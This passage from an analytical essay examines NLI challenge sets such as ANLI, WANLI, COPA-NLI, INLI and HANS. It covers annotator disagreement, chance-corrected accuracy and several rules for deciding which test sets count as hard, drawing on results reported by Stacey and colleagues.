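ANLI's difficulty is therefore partly specific to the models the workers were trying to fool. *Adversarial NLI* reports that BERT and XLNet did better on rounds 2 and 3 than the RoBERTa models used to collect them. In the study by Stacey and colleagues, RoBERTa-large scored 29.36% on round 2 and 28.28% on round 3, both below chance, while DeBERTa-large scored 41.53% and 37.13%. RoBERTa's scores probably understate how well it handles difficult text in general, which affects the comparison between encoder models and newer ones.

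The examples are also hard for several reasons. An expert tagged 500 development examples from each round and found that more than half in every round required outside facts or additional reasoning. Numbers and quantities, often dates and ages, mattered in 38% of the examples in round 1 and 32% in round 2, but far fewer in round 3. Round 3 also added new genres, so a low score there could come from the genre, the adversarial writing, or both. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela later tagged the full development sets by type of inference. Such tags let a researcher check whether a training method helps with, say, numbers, or only with the tricks that fooled RoBERTa.

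### Examples modelled on hard training data

In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) started from MNLI examples that were difficult for a model. They identified these with dataset cartography, which tracks a model's confidence in the correct label during training and how much that confidence changes. They then had GPT-3 write new examples with similar patterns of reasoning, which crowd workers revised and labelled. *WANLI* recommends this approach over asking people to write examples from scratch.

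WANLI comes closest to testing harder inference on familiar topics, at least for a model trained on MNLI. For a model trained on SNLI, the text is also new. Stacey and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini scored 60.62% on WANLI after training on SNLI and 65.54% after training on MNLI. So familiarity with the source helped, but the set remained difficult.

As with the hard SNLI examples, some of the MNLI examples may have been difficult only because they had no clear answer, and new examples that imitate them may be equally unclear. WANLI's kappa of 0.60 is the lowest in the table.

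### Other tasks converted into NLI

FEVER-NLI is built from a fact-checking dataset in which annotators judged whether Wikipedia supported a claim, refuted it, or did not provide enough information. These judgements became the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral. For example, one premise describes *Savages* as a 2012 American crime thriller directed by Oliver Stone, so the claim that it was exclusively a German film is labelled a contradiction.

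The conversion pairs each claim with evidence found by a retrieval system. If the system misses the sentence that supports a claim, the label may still be "entailment" even though the premise doesn't justify it. A model that correctly answers "neutral" would then be marked wrong.

COPA-NLI changes the original task more, because Stacey and colleagues put both of COPA's possible causes or effects into a single hypothesis. For the premise "The item was packaged in bubble wrap", one hypothesis is that "It was fragile" is a more likely cause than "It was small", and the correct label is entailment. They swapped the two choices to create a second example with the opposite label.

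Because of this swap, a model that never answers "entailment" scores exactly 50%. Several models come close to that. The three encoder models score between 50.92% and 51.38%. GPT-4o-mini scores 50.08% after training on MNLI, and between 50.02% and 50.24% with the three training strategies tested on top of it. These scores suggest that the models give the same answer regardless of the order of the choices.

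Models fine-tuned on SNLI may do worse on COPA-NLI because comparing likely causes does not fit the rule they learned. SNLI's annotators wrote entailments that were definitely true of the scene. Bubble wrap makes it more likely that an object is fragile, but does not prove that this is why someone wrapped it, so a model that follows SNLI's rule closely might answer "neutral". Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 92.30% on COPA-NLI with few-shot prompting, so it could judge likely causes, but it scored only 75.76% after fine-tuning on SNLI. The worked reasoning in the few-shot prompts may account for some of the difference.

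Uncertainty Sampling's gain on COPA-NLI could mean that GPT-4o-mini became better at judging causes, or just more likely to answer "entailment". Accuracy alone does not distinguish these explanations, but counting the model's answers by label would.

### INLI and a broader meaning of entailment

The two INLI sets allow a more direct test of what happens when the rule for choosing labels changes. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) wanted models to recognise what a text implies but does not state. They started from four existing datasets of indirect answers and social norms, such as the expectation that people do not throw food in restaurants. They used Gemini-Pro to turn the entries into premises with implied hypotheses, then to alter each of these to produce the other three types of hypothesis.

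One premise says that Jeanette reluctantly filed a complaint with her homeowners' association after many attempts to resolve a noise problem with her neighbour. The hypotheses are:

- Implied entailment: Jeanette feels that bad neighbours should be held accountable for disruptive behaviour.
- Explicit entailment: Jeanette filed a complaint about her neighbour's disruptive behaviour.
- Neutral: Jeanette feels that bad neighbours should be held accountable for parking violations.
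- Contradiction: Jeanette feels that bad neighbours should not be punished for disruptive behaviour.

Stacey and colleagues put the implied entailments in INLI-I and the other three types in INLI-NLI. The two sets therefore share their premises, topics and style, and neither has less familiar text than the other. They differ mainly in how much a reader may infer from the premise when labelling a hypothesis as entailed.

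Havaldar and colleagues start with the usual definition, in which an entailment is definitely correct given the premise. Their annotation instructions are looser for implied entailments, which a reader need only be able to reasonably infer. The first hypothesis about Jeanette meets this looser standard. Under the stricter definition, an annotator could defend labelling it "neutral", since someone might complain simply to get some sleep, with no view about what bad neighbours deserve.

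Models trained on earlier datasets seem to apply the stricter rule. Havaldar and colleagues trained a large T5 model on SNLI and found that it recognised 94.3% of explicit entailments but only 50.0% of implied ones. Training on MNLI gave 96.5% and 52.8%. The model recognised 71.4% of implied entailments after training on ANLI, which contains more of them than the other datasets, according to a classifier.

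A further experiment suggests that the model could learn the broader rule with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. A T5 model trained on SNLI, MNLI, ANLI and WANLI scored 77.8% on INLI with the two kinds of entailment merged. After further training on INLI, it scored 90.9%, while its scores on the other four datasets changed by about a point or less. Some of this gain may come from artefacts, because a model given only the hypotheses could identify 68.4% of the implied entailments.

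#### Accuracy on a set with one label

Stacey and colleagues describe INLI-I as the implied-entailment subset, so every item should have the label "entailment". Accuracy on it is therefore recall for that class, the share of implied entailments that the model labels as entailments. The set has no examples for which "entailment" is the wrong answer.

This makes a high score hard to interpret. Product of Experts nearly doubled DeBERTa-large's INLI-I score but lowered its average on the other challenge sets. This pattern would be expected if the model had started to predict "entailment" more often, although it could also be partly due to the model recognising implication better.

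Low scores have the opposite problem. With Short & Simple Generation, GPT-4o-mini's large loss on INLI-I came with a gain of 4.55 points on INLI-NLI. The model may have become stricter about entailment, which would cost it points on implied entailments but help it reject neutral and contradictory hypotheses. INLI has equal numbers of the four types, so its overall accuracy is:

(INLI-I + 3 × INLI-NLI) / 4

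Calculated this way from the published scores, accuracy on INLI as a whole is 75.5% for the baseline and 76.6% for Short & Simple Generation. The strategy therefore slightly improved accuracy on the dataset overall, yet INLI accounts for both the largest loss in the challenge group and a clear gain in the standard group. Moving INLI-I to another group would also change the average of the group it joins.

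The change of rule may explain much of Gemini's loss of accuracy on the challenge sets after fine-tuning. Its INLI-I score fell from 85.10% to 58.82%, and its COPA-NLI score fell by 16.54 points. These two drops make up 65% of Gemini's total loss across the challenge group, calculated from the published tables. Gemini also lost an average of 5.7 points on the other four sets, so the change of rule cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4o-mini's INLI-I score was about 61% both before and after fine-tuning, so it does not show the same pattern.

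Models can also learn a broader rule from data that seems to contain little evidence for it, so the only way to know which rule a model has learned is to test it. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* tested a BERT model trained on MNLI, which has very few examples of pragmatic inference. The model still treated "some" as implying "not all", a natural reading in conversation but not a logical entailment.

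### A diagnostic set for one shortcut

None of the eleven sets isolates a single weakness. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced HANS in 2019 to do this. It tests whether a model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.

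HANS has three equal parts. In the lexical overlap part, the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in any order. In the subsequence part, it copies an unbroken run of words, as when "The doctor near the actor danced" is paired with "The actor danced". In the constituent part, it copies a complete grammatical unit, as when "If the artist slept, the actor ran" is paired with "The artist slept". Half the examples in each part are entailments and half are not. A model that predicts entailment whenever it sees this overlap gets every entailment right and everything else wrong, so it scores 50%. Researchers need to report accuracy separately for each label to see this.

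The sentences in HANS are generated from templates, so the grammar determines each label and leaves little room for disagreement about it. A low score on HANS is therefore better evidence of a specific fault than a low score on WANLI, but it is much weaker evidence about performance on ordinary text, where such sentences are rare.

The three parts of HANS can also give different results. Among models with at least 85% accuracy on their own test data, Gupta and colleagues report a best score of 98.9% on the lexical overlap part, but 71.2% on the constituent part and 70.3% on the subsequence part. They also list 98.9% for HANS as a whole. If the other figures are right, this must be a mistake, because the average of three equal parts could not exceed about 80%.

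### What existing taxonomies would do with the eleven sets

Researchers have proposed general categories for distribution shift, which could replace a cut-off based on one model's score. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), Arora, Huang and He distinguish background shift, which changes features that do not determine the correct label, such as genre, from semantic shift, which changes features that do. The clearest semantic shift is a test set with classes that were absent from the training data. They found that the two main methods for detecting unfamiliar text worked best on different kinds of shift, and that both generally failed on challenge sets. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary of the paper, neither category fully captures what challenge sets change.

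The GenBench taxonomy comes from the review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, which Hupkes and colleagues published in journal form in 2023. It classifies each experiment by its motivation, the type of generalisation it tests, the type and source of the shift, and the stage at which the shift occurs. Most of these categories are the same for all eleven sets in this study. For the fine-tuned models, for example, the shift always occurs between the fine-tuning data and the test data. The type and source of the shift are more useful for distinguishing the sets.

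GenBench defines the type of shift in terms of probabilities. Let x be a premise and hypothesis, and y the correct label:

- In a covariate shift, p(x) changes, so the texts are different, but p(y | x) does not, so the same pair would still get the same label.
- In a label shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same pair could get a different label.
- In a full shift, both change.

Other researchers often use "label shift" to mean a change in how common each label is. That kind of shift also occurs in these test sets. SciTail, for example, has no contradictions.

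The table applies both taxonomies to the eleven sets. Some of the entries are judgement calls.

| Test set | Background or semantic | GenBench type | GenBench source | Group in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (both sets) | Background | Covariate | Naturally occurring | Standard |
| SciTail | Background | Covariate | Naturally occurring | Standard |
| FEVER-NLI | Background | Covariate | Naturally occurring | Standard |
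| INLI-NLI | Background | Covariate | Generated | Standard |
| ANLI (all three rounds) | Fits neither well | Covariate | Generated | Challenge |
| WANLI | Fits neither well | Covariate | Generated | Challenge |
| COPA-NLI | Closer to semantic | Full | Generated | Challenge |
| INLI-I | Closer to semantic | Full | Generated | Challenge |

Separating background shift from everything else gives the same two groups as the 70% cut-off. This supports Stacey and colleagues' view that their threshold distinguishes sets that differ in construction. The challenge group is still mixed, because ANLI and WANLI are in it for different reasons than COPA-NLI and INLI-I.

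GenBench would divide the sets in other ways. Grouping by type of shift separates COPA-NLI and INLI-I from the rest. ANLI and WANLI join the standard sets because their examples, though harder, follow much the same labelling rule as SNLI. Grouping by source moves INLI-NLI to the other group, since a language model generated it. Neither division measures difficulty, so a researcher who mainly wants to know whether a method helps with hard inferences would also need to record difficulty.

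### How disagreement between annotators limits accuracy

Even a perfect reader will sometimes disagree with the official labels. Suppose that 70% of the items in an invented test set are clear and 30% are contested, with 60% of readers preferring one label and 40% another. Five annotators vote on each item, and the majority decides the official label. On a contested item, the vote goes to the more popular label about 68% of the time. A model that always chose the more popular label would therefore score:

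0.70 + (0.30 × 0.68) = 0.90

No model could reliably score above 90%, because the remaining 10% depends on which five people voted. If a single annotator decided each label, the limit would be 88%.

In ChaosNLI (2020), Nie, Zhou and Bansal measured this kind of disagreement on real data. They collected 100 labels for each of about 3,100 SNLI and MNLI examples on which the original annotators had split three to two, and people still disagreed on many of them. Models of the time were almost always right where people strongly agreed, but barely better than guessing where they did not. Most of the models' common errors were on the contested examples.

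Disagreement probably explains some of the low scores on WANLI. In Stacey and colleagues' experiments, very different models score similarly on it, with RoBERTa-large lowest at 56.32% and few-shot Gemini reaching only 65.42%. On ANLI round 1, the same models range from about 40% to 80%. If many of WANLI's labels were doubtful, we would expect scores to barely improve with better models. But disagreement cannot explain all of the low scores, because models trained on WANLI's own data do much better. Gupta and colleagues report 78.3% for one such model, and Havaldar and colleagues report 82.5% for a model trained on WANLI and three other datasets.

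ANLI is in a better position because its labels were checked. Other annotators did not confirm the writer's label for about 38% of the model's apparent errors in round 1 and about half in rounds 2 and 3 (calculated from the published error rates). Searching for a model's mistakes can therefore produce many doubtful examples, which is why the builders excluded unconfirmed ones from the test sets. An expert questioned only 3–4% of the labels that remained in the development sets, so most of ANLI's difficulty is probably real.

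The dataset's six authors checked the labels on a small sample of INLI-I's implied entailments, after discussing practice examples together. Most of them agreed with the official label on 94% of the sample. This shows that people can apply INLI's rule consistently once they have learned it, so noise does not seem to be the reason for the 61% score. It does not show that someone following SNLI's instructions would choose the same labels, and the six authors acknowledge that readers from different cultures may disagree about what a text implies.

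One alternative is to compare a model's output with the spread of human judgements instead of a single correct label. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) does this using the probabilities that models give to the three labels. A model can then get credit for being unsure about an item on which people split 60 to 40.

That comparison requires many labels per item, which most of the eleven sets do not have. A check that needs fewer labels is to have several people relabel a small sample of each test set under the instructions used for the training data. If these annotators disagree with one another, the items are ambiguous. If they agree, but not with the official labels, the test set probably follows a different convention. A model's low score is good evidence of a failure in reasoning only if the annotators agree with the official labels.

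## Rules for deciding which test sets count as hard

Researchers use several rules to decide which test sets to call hard, and these rules classify some of the eleven sets in the study by Stacey and colleagues differently. Knowing how each set was created does not settle the classification. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are for the study's GPT-4o-mini baseline, and the differences and corrected scores are calculated from the published tables.

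### An accuracy threshold

The simplest rule is to run a reference model on every test set and call a set hard if the model scores below a fixed cut-off, such as 70%. This rule needs only one score per set, and other researchers can easily repeat it. The grouping also changes as models improve, because a set leaves the challenge group once the reference model reaches the cut-off.

There may be no obvious place for the cut-off. The widest gap between neighbouring scores in the study is between INLI-NLI at 80.21% and SciTail at 72.55%. A researcher who put the cut-off in the middle of that gap, at about 76%, would move SciTail and FEVER-NLI to the challenge group.

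Sets near the cut-off can also change groups by chance. The baseline's SciTail accuracy has a standard deviation of 3.4 points across the five seeds, and its average is 2.55 points above the 70% cut-off. A researcher who ran a single seed might well have put SciTail in the challenge group.

A fixed cut-off also ignores the differences in chance level between the test sets.

### Correcting for chance

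The usual correction rescales accuracy so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

ANLI round 1 has three equally common labels, so chance accuracy is 1/3, and correcting for chance turns the baseline's 65.98% into (0.6598 − 0.3333) / 0.6667 = 0.49. SciTail has two labels. If chance is 1/2, 72.55% becomes (0.7255 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.45. After this correction, SciTail, the standard set, looks slightly harder than ANLI round 1, the challenge set.

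That difference of 0.04 is too small to rely on, since SciTail's standard deviation of 3.4 points becomes about 0.07 on the corrected scale. The gap is wider if the chance baseline is the accuracy from always giving the most common label. About 60% of SciTail's items are neutral, so the corrected score falls to (0.7255 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.31, below all three rounds of ANLI.

| Test set | Group | Accuracy (%) | Corrected for equal guessing | Corrected for most common label |
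|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI mismatched | Standard | 87.24 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| MNLI matched | Standard | 86.93 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| INLI-NLI | Standard | 80.21 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| SciTail | Standard | 72.55 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| FEVER-NLI | Standard | 71.21 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| ANLI round 1 | Challenge | 65.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| INLI-I | Challenge | 61.42 | 0.42 | Undefined |
| WANLI | Challenge | 60.62 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
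| ANLI round 2 | Challenge | 58.10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| COPA-NLI | Challenge | 56.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| ANLI round 3 | Challenge | 55.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The SciTail result depends partly on how Stacey and colleagues scored "contradiction" answers, which they do not specify. There are two possibilities:

- If "contradiction" always counts as wrong, a model picking among three labels at random would score 33%. With that as chance, SciTail's corrected score is 0.59, which makes it easier than ANLI round 1.
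- If "contradiction" counts as correct on neutral items, random picking would score about 53%, and the corrected score is 0.41.

SciTail counts as harder than ANLI round 1 if chance is set anywhere above about 46%. The 60% obtained by always guessing the most common label is well above that under either scoring method, but it is a demanding standard because a model trained on SNLI cannot have learned from that data that most SciTail items are neutral.

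Researchers can set the threshold on the corrected score. On a set with three equally common labels, 70% accuracy is equivalent to a corrected score of 0.55. To reach 0.55, the model would need 77.5% accuracy on a set with two equally common labels, and 82% on SciTail if chance is 60%. A threshold of 0.55 would move SciTail to the challenge group and leave FEVER-NLI just inside the standard group.

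The formula fails for INLI-I because a chance level of 100% makes its denominator zero. Merging the set with INLI-NLI avoids this. Half of the merged items are entailments, so the merged accuracy of 75.5% becomes 0.51 after correction for chance. INLI as a whole would therefore pass a 70% threshold but fall just below the corrected one.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) proposes replacing chance as the baseline with the score of a model that is given only the hypotheses. ELECTRA-Small, a small encoder model, scored 89.4% on SNLI with the premise and hypothesis, and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. Its corrected score is 0.84 with a chance baseline of one third, but 0.72 with the hypothesis-only baseline.

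This version gives less credit for accuracy that a model could have got from annotation artefacts. But it may be too strict, because a model can reason correctly about an item that a shortcut would also get right. To group test sets this way, researchers would have to run a hypothesis-only model for each one.

### A drop from in-distribution accuracy

Another rule uses the drop in a model's accuracy from its in-distribution test set to the OOD set. This accounts for how well the model learned the task.

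Gupta and colleagues used this rule in 2023 to check whether the test sets then common in robustness research were still useful. They collected the combinations of training and test data in 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and kept those whose training dataset appeared in at least four of the papers. This left 101 train-test splits, covering NLI and other tasks such as sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters and averaged each result over three seeds.

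A split counted as uninformative if at least one model scored above 90% in-distribution and lost no more than 3 points on the out-of-distribution set, a margin that allowed for random variation. Fourteen splits met these conditions, and on most of them even a small model reached both thresholds. The models are now old, so the fourteen splits are mainly of historical interest.

Gupta and colleagues classed a split as uncertain if the drop was small but in-distribution accuracy was below 90%, since a gap might appear as models improved. The 90% condition matters because a model that has barely learned the task has little accuracy to lose.

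None of the eleven sets in Stacey and colleagues' study would count as uninformative under this rule. The baseline scores 92.47% on SNLI, and its smallest drop is 5.23 points, on mismatched MNLI. Ranking the sets by drop gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, because every drop is measured from the same 92.47%. A cut-off of 70% accuracy is therefore the same as a cut-off of 22.47 points lost. The two rules can differ only when researchers compare models with different in-distribution scores.

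Differences in chance level also distort accuracy drops. On COPA-NLI, a model that guesses between the two labels still gets 50%, a drop of 42 points from 92.47%. On ANLI, which has three labels, guessing would produce a drop of 59 points.

### Choosing test sets for the largest drop

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, used the drop rule to build a benchmark called BOSS. They argued that researchers often chose OOD sets because they were popular, and that some of these sets closely resembled the training data or were too easy. BOSS covers five language tasks, with one training dataset and three OOD test sets for each. The selection works as follows:

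1. Choose a large training dataset with varied text, so that a model can learn the task as a whole.
2. Gather candidate test sets from different text sources and discard those whose meaning is too close to the training data. To measure this, Yuan and colleagues used SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and compared the averages for each pair of datasets.
3. Fine-tune a reference model on the training dataset and test it on the remaining candidates. For each text source, give priority to the set with the largest drop.

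The reference model was T5-large for most tasks, including NLI. In the sentiment task, it was trained on Amazon product reviews and scored 90.94% on them. It scored 92.69% on IMDb film reviews but only 75.16% on SST, which also contains film reviews. BOSS therefore includes SST but not IMDb.

For NLI, the training dataset is MNLI, and the test sets are ANLI, WANLI and ContractNLI. Each premise in ContractNLI is a whole contract, and every contract is paired with the same list of hypotheses.

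Yuan and colleagues tested five established methods for improving robustness on BOSS. Some helped slightly in certain cases, but none was significantly better than ordinary fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuned models did best on in-distribution data, given enough training data, while large language models with examples in the prompt did better on out-of-distribution data. Stacey and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini follow the same pattern.

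The result for the five methods applies only to difficult shifts, because the selection removes easier ones. A benchmark containing only sets like ANLI and WANLI could miss most of the benefit of a method such as Short & Simple Generation, which helped mainly on the standard group. Selecting for large drops also favours test sets with unreliable labels or a different label convention.

A model's drop on ANLI can grow as the model gets better at the original task. Yuan and colleagues trained models of different sizes on MNLI while varying the number of training steps, the amount of data and how much of the model they updated. As MNLI accuracy rose, ANLI accuracy first fell and then recovered, staying below 40% throughout. This may be because models learn shortcuts early in training, and ANLI's writers chose examples on which such shortcuts fail.

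### The designers' intent

Researchers can also group test sets by what their builders wanted to test instead of by scores. This needs no reference model and lets researchers fix the groups before they see any results, which makes it harder to choose a grouping that favours a particular method.

People who build test sets usually explain their aims. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) starts from the concern that high scores on SNLI and MNLI may come from the many easy examples in their test sets. Each of its tests therefore targets a particular linguistic difficulty, and some alter existing examples without changing the correct label.

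Other challenge sets target known shortcuts. According to *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), builders usually adapt in-distribution examples so that the shortcut no longer works, and researchers treat a low score as a sign that the model relies on the shortcut. The best models of the time scored below random guessing on some of these sets. A score below chance is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a low score above chance, because a model that had learned nothing would score close to chance.

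A test set's intended difficulty is often a good guide to its actual difficulty. *Counterfactual Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Training Deep Networks* (2021) describes the three rounds of ANLI as increasingly hard. All six fine-tuned models that Stacey and colleagues compared, including the encoder models, score highest on round 1 and lowest on round 3. Gupta and colleagues found that every split with out-of-distribution accuracy below 44% used a challenge set.

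A test set built to be hard may not be hard, and the parts of one challenge set can differ widely in difficulty. In Gupta and colleagues' results, the best accuracy on each part of the NLI Diagnostics, a collection of handwritten examples grouped by linguistic phenomenon, ranged from 30.0% to 95.0%. For the 2018 stress tests, the range was 76.8% to 90.6%.

The aims behind test sets also become outdated. The title of the original MNLI paper calls the dataset a "challenge corpus", but MNLI is now the easiest dataset in the study's standard group.

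### The difficulty of single examples

Most test sets contain both easy and hard items, so researchers can sort the items instead of the sets. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) does this to test for shortcuts without also changing the source of the text. An item is easy if a shortcut from the training data leads to the right answer, and hard if it leads to the wrong one.

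*HypoNLI* (2020) applies a similar rule to word patterns in the hypothesis. An item is easy if every pattern points to the correct label, and hard if every pattern points to a wrong one. *HypoNLI* leaves out items with conflicting patterns. In SNLI, the two subsets together contain about 2,100 items, roughly a fifth of the test set.

Subsets like these can be too small for precise comparisons. The NLI subsets in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* contain 76 easy items and 333 hard ones. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 76 items has a standard error of 4.6 points, which is larger than most of the gains that Stacey and colleagues report.

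#### Using a model's behaviour during training

The methods above only find difficulty that comes from known shortcuts. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) sets out the more general method that WANLI's builders used to find difficult examples. After each pass through the training data, researchers record the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The average over all passes is called confidence, and the standard deviation is called variability. Here are three invented items:

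| Item | Probability of the correct label after passes 1 to 4 | Confidence | Variability | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.04 | Easy |
| B | 0.20, 0.85, 0.35, 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.28 | Ambiguous |
| C | 0.10, 0.08, 0.12, 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 | Hard |

The model learns item A almost at once, keeps changing its prediction for B, and never learns C. Variability on WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning test, was much the same when training stopped early, so the method does not require a full training run.

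In 2024, Cosma and colleagues built on this work to divide the test sets of SNLI and MNLI into easy, ambiguous and hard items. These are the splits that Stacey and colleagues used, and the baseline's accuracy on each part, in per cent, was:

| Test set | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 97.47 | 89.68 | 67.98 |
| MNLI matched | 91.89 | 80.90 | 59.27 |

Each row shows one source at different levels of difficulty, and each column compares two sources at the same difficulty. Moving from SNLI to MNLI lowers accuracy by 5.6 to 8.8 points. Moving from easy to hard items lowers it by 29.5 points in SNLI and 32.6 in MNLI, so difficulty again affects this model's accuracy more than an unfamiliar source does.

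The comparison is only approximate, because items classed as hard in SNLI need not be as difficult as those classed as hard in MNLI.

The table also shows that a test set's average can hide low scores on its hard items. MNLI belongs to the standard group, but the baseline scores 59.27% on MNLI's hard items, almost the same as its Challenge-OOD average of 59.62%. The baseline falls below the 70% cut-off even on the hard part of SNLI, which is in-distribution.

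The main practical problem is that commercial providers do not let customers follow a model's predictions during training, as Stacey and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore have to sort the items with a different model, and an item that is hard for that model may be easy for the one under test.

### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who have answered different questions. It uses answers from many respondents, either people or models, to estimate the difficulty of each item and the ability of each respondent at the same time.

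A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the respondent's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and c is the probability of guessing correctly. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the item separates stronger respondents from weaker ones.

Suppose an item has three labels, so that c is 1/3, and a is 1. The probability P of a correct answer is 67% for a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty, 51% for a model one unit weaker, and 82% for a model one unit stronger. The formula accounts for guessing through c, so (P − c) / (1 − c) leaves only the part that depends on ability and difficulty.

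A researcher could call a test set hard if the average difficulty of its items is high. Because difficulty is estimated from many models, one unusual model's failure has little effect on it. Discrimination can also help identify bad items. If strong models tend to get an item wrong and weak models tend to get it right, the official label may be wrong.

Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of NLI and sentiment items from human answers. They found that an item's difficulty for people affected how likely neural networks were to get it right. As the networks trained on more data, they learned the easy items faster than the hard ones. Difficulty for people therefore helps predict difficulty for models, at least for the models of 2017.

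The method needs every respondent's answer to every item, or at least to a large sample of them. Papers usually publish only averages, so researchers would have to run many models themselves or obtain the original predictions.

The standard version also assumes that a single ability explains all the answers, which seems doubtful for these test sets. After fine-tuning on SNLI, Gemini-2.0-Flash beats Command R by 19.16 points on COPA-NLI but trails it by 8.02 points on INLI-I, so neither is more able on every test set. More complex versions allow for several abilities, but they need even more data.

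### Matching the rule to the question

No single rule works for every purpose, so researchers should start with what they want to find out:

| Question | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Which test sets does this model still handle badly? | A threshold on chance-corrected accuracy |
| How much accuracy does a model lose outside its training data? | The drop from in-distribution accuracy, provided that accuracy is high |
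| Does a method fix a known weakness? | The designers' intent, with a separate score for each challenge set |
| Does a method help with harder inferences? | Easy, ambiguous and hard items within each dataset |
| Which test sets are hard for models in general? | Item response theory, with answers from many models |

Stacey and colleagues' threshold works for finding where a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini performs poorly, although SciTail's place in the standard group is doubtful after correcting for chance. Their claim that harder training examples help with harder test data is about how difficult the inferences are. Splitting each dataset by difficulty tests this claim more directly, because the source and label convention stay the same.

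## Choosing the model whose accuracy defines the groups

Grouping test sets by accuracy requires a reference model. Stacey and colleagues used their GPT-4o-mini baseline, but readers can also apply the 70% rule to the other models in the study's tables. The groupings and changes in accuracy below are calculated from those tables, except for the published groups and averages.

### The challenge group under each model

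| Reference model | Test sets below 70% | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 10,000 pairs (published groups) | ANLI rounds 1, 2 and 3, COPA-NLI, INLI-I, WANLI | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 5,000 pairs | The same six | 6 |
| Command R, fine-tuned | The same six | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 20,000 pairs | The same six and SciTail | 7 |
| RoBERTa-large, DeBERTa-base or DeBERTa-large | The same six and FEVER-NLI | 7 |
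| GPT-4o-mini, few-shot | ANLI rounds 2 and 3, COPA-NLI, INLI-I, WANLI | 5 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, fine-tuned | ANLI rounds 2 and 3, INLI-I, WANLI | 4 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, few-shot | ANLI round 3, WANLI | 2 |

ANLI round 3 and WANLI are hard for every model in the table, and INLI-NLI and the two MNLI sets are easy for every model. Which group each of the other six sets falls into depends on the reference model.

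Some sets cross the threshold only narrowly. SciTail moves into the challenge group when the reference model is GPT-4o-mini trained on 20,000 pairs, which scores 69.65% on it. It would also move if the reference were the Random Sampling control, which scores 69.56%. This is another sign that SciTail's place in the standard group is partly due to chance.

The published groups still have good support. Command R, a model from a different company, gives the same six sets. So does GPT-4o-mini when trained on MNLI instead of SNLI, at least for the nine sets in both experiments. The large departures come from Gemini and few-shot prompting.

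### Grouping by a score measured after fine-tuning

Stacey and colleagues compare few-shot prompting with fine-tuning and conclude that fine-tuning reduces accuracy outside the training data, particularly on challenging test sets. They use the fine-tuned scores both to group the test sets and to calculate the reduction. If fine-tuning greatly reduces accuracy on a test set, that set is more likely to fall below 70% and be classed as challenging, so the reduction counts as a loss on challenging data.

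A medical trial would have the same problem if researchers gave patients a drug and only afterwards sorted them into severe and mild cases. If the drug made some mild cases worse, those patients would be counted as severe, and the drug would seem to harm mainly severe cases.

For GPT-4o-mini, only ANLI round 1 changed group. Its few-shot accuracy of 77.00% would make it a standard set, but fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 65.98%, so the loss of 11.02 points was included in the challenge average. SciTail nearly changed group too. Its accuracy was 84.62% with few-shot prompting, 76.54% after fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs, 72.55% after 10,000 and 69.65% after 20,000. A researcher who used the largest training set would have classed SciTail as a challenge set because of the same loss in accuracy they wanted to measure.

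For Gemini, fine-tuning pushed two sets below the line: INLI-I and ANLI round 2, which fell from 71.50% to 64.10%.

### The cost of fine-tuning under other groupings

The next table shows how much accuracy changes, in percentage points, between few-shot prompting and fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI pairs. Only the grouping differs between rows.

| Reference model for the groups | GPT-4o-mini, challenge | GPT-4o-mini, standard | Gemini, challenge | Gemini, standard |
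|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on 10,000 pairs, or Command R | −5.13 | −3.40 | −10.95 | +2.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on 20,000 pairs | −6.13 | −1.24 | −9.26 | +2.58 |
| Any of the three encoders | −4.73 | −3.68 | −9.57 | +3.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini, few-shot | −3.96 | −4.67 | −11.73 | +0.69 |
| Gemini, fine-tuned | −3.10 | −5.06 | −10.53 | −1.77 |
| Gemini, few-shot | −3.61 | −4.51 | −4.22 | −5.12 |

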